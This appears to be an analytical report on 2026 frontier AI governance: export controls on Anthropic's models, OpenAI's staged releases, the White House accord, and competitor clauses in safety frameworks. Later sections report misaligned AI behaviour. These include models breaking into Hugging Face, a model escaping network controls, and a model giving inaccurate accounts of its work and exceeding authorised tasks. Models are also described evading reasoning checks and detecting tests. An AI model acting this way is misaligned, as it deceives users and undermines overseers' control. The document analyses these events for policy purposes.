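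Lawyers doubted that export law covered access to Fable. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the foreigner has to receive the technology itself, such as source code. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy the model through its answers, but the same rule leaves out compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

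The order was also poorly suited to the stated danger, because an American criminal could bypass Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

### Two accounts of the same day

Officials say they tried persuasion before imposing the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals).

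People close to Anthropic describe a much more abrupt process. They told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. They also said Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denies that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything.

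The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears about who was using Mythos. A rule against foreign users makes more sense as a response to those fears than to Amazon's report.

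Anthropic replied that the report showed nothing special about Fable. It tested the same work on other models and says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

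Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, but officials had little time to establish that on the Friday. The warning they received came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had good reason not to exaggerate. A pause of a few days to check the warning would have been easy to defend. But Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and the models still stayed offline for another two weeks.

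### How Fable came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait, although some also ran essential infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

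Fable returned with its stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the new classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to make Fable safer.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers access to any future model that advances abilities that matter to national security, along with its safeguards, before a broad release. It will assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing capacity for their research, and tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

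Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging such reports, because developers and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale has four parts: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's report would score very low on the first part, since weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so it unsurprisingly supports Anthropic's side. But even a rough scale would have let both sides argue on 12 June about something more specific than whether Fable was dangerous.

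### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, and it submitted names to the government, which responded to them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). About 20 organisations got the model the day after OpenAI agreed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it.

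OpenAI complied but wrote that this sort of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It said it had accepted the delay as the surest way to release the model widely within weeks. OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in phases. GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, but the company was unsure how fully its tests covered what people might do with the model.

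CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay achieved something if those changes strengthened the safeguards, but we can't tell from Altman's remark whether they did.

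When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the June executive order but is harder to reconcile with what other officials said. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A week before the denial, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

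OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But it had just seen the government take a rival's best model off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done without that example.

### Who gained?

Customers could use the two companies' best models at different times:

| Dates (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Glasswing partners | Not released |
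| 12–26 June | Offline | Offline | Not released |
| 26–30 June | Offline | Over 100 US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| 1–8 July | Public | Vetted organisations | Approved partners |
| From 9 July | Public | Vetted organisations | Public |

Anthropic lost 18 days of Fable sales, but OpenAI was in a poor position to take advantage. Its best public model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored slightly below Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling. Sol reached the public eight days after Fable returned.

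Fable was therefore on public sale for about 11 days before Sol joined it, three in June and eight in July. If the government had left both companies alone and OpenAI had released Sol to everyone on 26 June, Fable would have had a head start of 17 days. If the government had restricted only Anthropic, the head start would have been three days, followed by five in which customers could buy Sol but not Fable. The government's delay of Sol therefore restored about eight of the 14 days of head start that Anthropic had lost.

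This calculation may be too favorable to the government. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing after 26 June, so Sol might not have reached the public before 9 July in any case. Fable would then have been the only one of the two available for 30 days instead of 11.

The lasting harm to Anthropic is harder to measure. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off its models again. Foreign customers had learned that they could lose access over a dispute in Washington that didn't involve them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this risk gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. OpenAI faces the same doubt abroad because the government held back its model too.

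OpenAI gained politically. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the table, trying to restore access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI complied voluntarily to avoid something more coercive and keep its freedom to object in principle. In the short run, complying worked better for OpenAI than arguing had for Anthropic, although OpenAI also had the advantage of going second.

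### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the intervention?

Anthropic had said publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why, in that case, the company released Fable at all, and why it then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claims to want.

Thompson's answer is partly commercial. A developer that only rents out a model risks becoming interchangeable with cheaper rivals, so it needs to get close to its users and learn from how they work. It can cite safety to justify many steps in that direction, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days or refusing to help competitors. But he thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that nobody else takes the dangers of AI seriously enough, and that they should therefore have the final say over it, even against the government.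 He finds that more worrying than cynicism, because sincere people can excuse almost anything they do.

He also thinks that critics of the order miss the point when they say Mythos wasn't powerful enough to justify it. Even if it wasn't, he argues, the next model or the one after will be, so a clash was coming anyway. That is a good reason to expect governments to get involved but a weak defence of this order, because if officials act on a report that doesn't show much, developers will be less likely to believe them when a serious one arrives.

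Anthropic can fairly answer the charge of inconsistency. It said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. A company can want that and still object to a letter that gives no specific reasons. But Anthropic kept Fable on sale when officials asked it to stop, and withdrew it only under a legal order. A company might do this whether it thought itself the best judge or believed officials had misread the evidence.

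Some people who worry about AI risk drew almost the opposite lesson from Thompson's. They hope that a careful developer will get ahead of its rivals and use the lead to slow down when AI starts to automate AI research. They thought Anthropic had such a lead. It had also accepted disadvantages that others hadn't, by annoying customers with unusually strict filters and publicising what its own model could do. The government then punished it for a weakness that its competitors' models shared. If a lead lasts only a few months, losing nearly three weeks of it matters, especially when the order also bars many of the company's own researchers from using its best model.

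The argument is strongest as a point about incentives. An official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A developer could conclude that it is safer to say less about its models' abilities. However, OpenAI received its own request two weeks later for a model it had described as less dangerous, so keeping quiet might not have helped Anthropic for long. The disputes over the partner list and military uses of Claude also had little to do with Anthropic's warnings. The warnings probably affected which company the government confronted first, and how quickly, more than whether it would confront anyone.

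The government's intervention may not have reduced Anthropic's lead much, because its researchers could fall back on Opus 4.8 and the government delayed Sol too. Anthropic was also selling Fable as fast as it could install the hardware, which is evidence against the hope that a careful developer will use a lead to slow down.

### The case for a government check

A developer gains from releasing a model early, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on others, such as banks and hospitals that attackers might break into. A government can weigh that harm without having a share sale to protect. It may also know things about foreign attackers that the developer doesn't, and with early access it can repair its own systems before everyone gets the model. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, welcomed the June executive order but said voluntary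 rules weren't enough. He wants the government to have the power to block releases that threaten national security, CGTN (2026) reported.

Many critics of the June episode accept some version of this but object to the method. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has argued that the US has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A company ruled against under such a system has no published standard to cite and no way to appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He had thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

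Formal rules also have dangers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that established companies could shape a review process until only a few models get through. Small developers can't easily station engineers in Washington for two weeks, as OpenAI did.

Early access alone wouldn't have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but they hadn't settled what kind of finding would justify stopping a release, so they had to argue about it in an afternoon.

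### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It did not publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies saw the document at a meeting where they couldn't photograph it, and have since had to work largely from memory. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

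The framework covers closed models with the most advanced abilities and national security risks, but people briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it has no clear definition of "state of the art". It excludes open models, which is odd from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas the developer of a closed model can still add a classifier to fix a problem found later.

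### The September accord and its deadlines

The government took a lighter approach on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the review that Trump ordered in June, since the companies would now mostly police themselves.

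Each signatory promised internal controls on its models, a team and an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should detect dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop models from breaking into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord has no legal force, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor. Companies choose and pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the auditors' findings.

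The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place, and aim to have the board committee review compliance |

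None of these steps has to happen before a particular model comes out. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and release a new flagship the next morning, before the auditor had examined anything. The accord calls for controls during training as well as after release, so a company that keeps its promise should notice some problems earlier. But the company can decide for itself whether they are serious enough to delay the launch.

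The accord could still affect releases indirectly. An auditor's warning would reach independent directors, who might find it awkward to approve a launch with the warning on file. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. For now, showing models to the government before release remains voluntary, and developers do so under the unpublished framework or testing partnerships like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

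## Do safety requirements hold when a rival is ahead?

In 2026 OpenAI mostly kept to its safety requirements while it was level with Anthropic or slightly behind. It slowed work on one flagship and cancelled the release of another. But both companies' written rules allow less caution when competitors are careless, and OpenAI never had to choose between its standards and falling many months behind.

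### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chooses 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

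A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and both know it. Their enmity is 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own. The leader wants to be careful and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0. The other team can now win by choosing a safety level just under 0.6, which gives it almost a 60% chance of success, worth almost 0.6. If it lets the leader win, it can expect only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it does better by cutting its precautions and overtaking.

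The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions until its safety level falls to 0.6. At that point, the other team would have to go below 0.3 to overtake it, and has no reason to, because staying behind already gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader is less cautious when its rival is close. If the lead in this example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the leader's safety level would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%.

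In this model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk can also rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if each team knows both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

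### How releases differ from the race

The modeled race happens once and has one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release a new flagship every couple of months. A developer that loses a month can win customers back with its next model, so a delay does less harm than it would in the modeled race. But developers use their models to help build the next ones, so a company that keeps a strong model from its own researchers may also fall behind on its next model.

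Developers can also reverse many releases. Anthropic took Fable offline within hours in June, and either company can tighten a classifier overnight. This makes it more reasonable to release a model before every doubt is settled. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm if an attacker has already used it to break into a hospital's computer systems, and developers can't recall open-weight models.

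Rivals can see each other's release dates, prices and test scores, but little of each other's safety work. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. A developer that wrongly assumes its rivals are careless may cut its own precautions for no reason.

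OpenAI proposes, as a remedy, shared standards that apply when models pass certain levels of capability. To help establish a common measure, it published its progress over time on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the race model, telling rivals how capable you are could make things worse, but the teams in that model choose their precautions separately. Armstrong and his co-authors also suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than competition would otherwise allow, and such an agreement would need a common way to measure capability.

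The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, some safety measures hold a developer back far more than others. Anthropic's newest research classifier might add less than 1% to the cost of running an AI model, while a pause in training can stop progress altogether. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for refusing to pause than for removing an inexpensive classifier.

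### What the safety frameworks say about competitors

OpenAI's safety framework has two main capability thresholds. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

In the same April 2025 update, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

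The last condition matters most. If every developer obeyed it, none could be the first to drop its safeguards below the others', so the clause couldn't start a downward spiral by itself. But a single careless company that isn't bound by the clause could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Developers could also disagree about whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", especially since OpenAI says it can't see what standards other companies apply.

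Anthropic had a similar provision earlier, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

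The old policy's main text was much firmer. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach with one that separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic promises to do alone, including publishing regular risk reports.

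Version 3.0 also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. So the promise to delay does not apply when a rival is ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

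Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

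Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that moving from an unconditional promise to one that depends on others was a massive change. The 2024 footnote shows that the old promise was never completely unconditional, but someone who read only the main text would have expected Anthropic to pause whatever its rivals did.

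Anthropic strengthened outside scrutiny somewhat in April. According to its record of changes, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These reviews could expose a poor decision, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

Google DeepMind also said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one developer adopted them.

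In November Anthropic went further than its promise seems to have required. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new flagships. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, which freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues. By one index, its flagship was roughly level with OpenAI's at the time, so it delayed training without a comfortable lead.

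Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new flagship to help develop future models. In the same essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between his recommendation and what Anthropic is willing to do by itself may roughly measure how much competition affects the company's caution, though Anthropic said it might lengthen the wait later.

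Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### If the danger exists anyway

The competitor clauses are based on the marginal-risk argument that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

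Suppose 100 criminals could each carry out an attack with an unfiltered flagship model, and a filter would stop 90 of them. If 70 of the 100 could do the same thing with an open-weight model, the filter matters only for the other 30, and it prevents about 27 attacks instead of 90. It still interrupts harmless users just as often, so it may no longer be worth having.

Anthropic used a version of this argument in June 2026 when it defended Fable to the government, and OpenAI used one in July when it warned against blocking too much.

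But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and the 100 criminals can use either. If only one company filters its model, all 100 use the other, and the filter stops no attacks. If both companies use the same filter, 90 attacks fail. When neither has a filter, each can truthfully say that adding one alone would be pointless, even though together they could prevent most of the harm.

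A developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring danger against a fixed baseline. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, OpenAI defines one level of biological risk by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can't fall below that level just because a rival has since released something equally dangerous. But the fixed baseline affects only how dangerous the model is rated, and OpenAI could still use the competitor clause in its other framework to reduce the safeguards.

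Developers also need to show that the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere, and similar scores on general tests aren't enough to show this. In June, Opus 4.8 nearly matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but was far behind at writing exploits. Someone who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that restricting Mythos achieved little.

Delaying a capability can be worthwhile even when it is certain to spread. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's most capable systems. He also cites his colleague Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best AI to repair important systems before attackers have anything as good. For example, a safeguard that works for only six months could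 still protect a hospital that needs three months to fix its software.

The marginal-risk argument hardly applies when the danger is that a model will do something its user never asked for. If OpenAI's agent deletes a customer's files, the loss is no smaller because a rival's agent might have done the same. Much of OpenAI's caution in 2026 concerned this kind of danger.

### The slowdown over Astra

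In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unfinished model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a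 model's development specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April for similar reasons, but that decision concerned release rather than development.

The slowdown is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's requirements had some force. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and while its best public model scored slightly below both Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index. In its three main posts about the slowdown, it didn't mention competitors or invoke the clause that might have let it relax the requirements. But its models had just broken into someone else's computers, which gave it strong reason to slow down even without a written framework.

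By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. Under OpenAI's framework, a threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

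In an outside test, however, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through other people's software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra may therefore have learned to behave well in situations like the Hugging Face break-in without becoming equally trustworthy in others.

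OpenAI gave organisations in its Daybreak programme access to Astra a few days before ordinary subscribers. This was a sensible way to help defenders, but OpenAI probably gave up little by doing it, because these organisations were among the customers it most wanted to win. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

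### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be working offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the company missed its own target.

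OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later built Control Room, a system that can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI also had problems with a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and said on 28 September that it would not release it in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

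Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become better at persisting with hard tasks, but that a more persistent agent may also be more likely to push through a limit when it should stop and ask. OpenAI could presumably have advertised the persistence and hoped that customers would tolerate the downside, so cancelling the release is some of the strongest evidence that its safety standards can override its commercial plans. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only six days earlier.

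OpenAI also tightened its procedures. On the day of the announcement, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. But the reviews remain largely internal. OpenAI says its safety advisers "may" examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

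### Did the standard slip in November?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused work in August because an unfinished flagship might have reached that level, but by November the company was selling an everyday model that had.

This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had relaxed its safety requirements. The framework allows a Critical model if it has sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI had spent the autumn working on safeguards. OpenAI also made the new models refuse more requests for help with hacking.

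A better reason for doubt is how the new models report on their work. Infobae reports that OpenAI found both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had run into, and that it was still investigating why. OpenAI had given poor communication with users as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some checks on its written reasoning, and showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it.

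OpenAI said the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, so GPT-6.2 may have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI shelved. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it would have rejected in September, because Fable 5.2 was already on sale. Outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, and the pass mark OpenAI used for each model, to tell which explanation is right.

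### What the caution cost OpenAI

| Step in 2026 | Length | Did OpenAI lose time against rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Probably, since it affected models meant for release |
| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August | Yes, but mainly on later versions of Astra |
| Early access to GPT-6 Astra for security customers | A few days | Hardly any |
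| Stop after the incident of 20 September | 11 days | Yes |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | About two and a half to seven weeks until the next flagship | Yes |
| Stricter cybersecurity defaults in GPT-6.2 | No known delay | No, but the models became less useful for security work |

The estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra depends on when in October OpenAI would have released it. The delay probably did less commercial damage than you would expect from its length. GPT-6 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, so OpenAI wasn't selling an obviously inferior flagship while customers waited. Fable 5.2 was on sale for only eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

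OpenAI says the September stop came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, because OpenAI couldn't train its most capable models for 11 days, while Anthropic presumably could keep training its own. But OpenAI doesn't quantify the loss, and engineers can do other useful work during a pause.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A job that used all of a fixed amount of hardware would have to shrink by about a sixth to make room for monitoring (1 − 1/1.2). A rival that skipped this monitoring could use that sixth for more training every day, not just during a pause.

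## Can outsiders tell safety from scarce computing capacity or commercial motives?

Outsiders can often work out why a developer imposed a limit, but they can't be sure why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company didn't yet have safeguards it trusted for the model, and it may not have had the chips to serve it widely. Either problem could explain the decision, which also brought Anthropic a lot of attention.

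### What each motive predicts

A developer may keep its best model from most customers because it worries about misuse, is short of chips or wants to make more money. These motives should lead it to make different choices in other respects:

| | Worry about misuse | Shortage of chips | Higher prices or publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Approved customers need not pay more | High enough to hold demand down to what the chips can serve | As high as customers will pay |
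| Topics blocked | Those that could help an attacker | None | Those that help competitors, or that customers will pay extra to unlock |
| Customers admitted | Those it can trust, including some who bring in little money | Few, or those who pay most for the computing they use | Big spenders and famous names |
| Timing of wider release | When safeguards work or defenders have repaired their software | When chips arrive or the model gets cheaper to run | Around a rival's launch or a share sale |
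| After new chips arrive | The limit stays | The limit loosens | The limit loosens only if that raises profit |

The blocked topics are the most useful clue to a developer's motive. A question about viruses takes about as much computing as an equally long one about French history, so a developer that only wanted to save computing capacity would have no reason to treat them differently. It would save more by sending long programming jobs to a cheaper model.

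Price is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 1,000 jobs a day, each job costs it $1 to run, and customers would buy 1,000 jobs a day at $5 each or 3,000 at $2. It will charge $5 whether it is maximizing profit or just short of chips. If it then gets enough chips for 3,000 jobs a day, a developer that wants to serve as many people as it can afford to will cut the price to $2. One that wants the most profit will keep the price at $5, because it makes $4,000 a day at that price and would make only $3,000 at $2.

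Publicity is probably the hardest motive to detect. A company that only wanted to look responsible would block dangerous topics and choose respected partners, just as a responsible company would.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release without new safeguards, and that defenders needed a head start. The model does seem to have been unusually good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines cybersecurity tests into one index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two models, perhaps because an early version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

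OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, it seemed only slightly worse than Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Since OpenAI released that model, danger alone may not have forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos. But OpenAI may have had better safeguards, more chips or a greater tolerance for risk, and the comparison can't show which of these explains the companies' different decisions.

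Anthropic's behaviour in June supports its explanation. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers lowered the model's performance on cybersecurity tests to about the level of Opus 4.8, so the public got little more hacking ability than it already had. The company had said in April that it was waiting for better safeguards, and it released the model once it had them. Its explanation is more believable because it gave the reason in advance and then acted on it.

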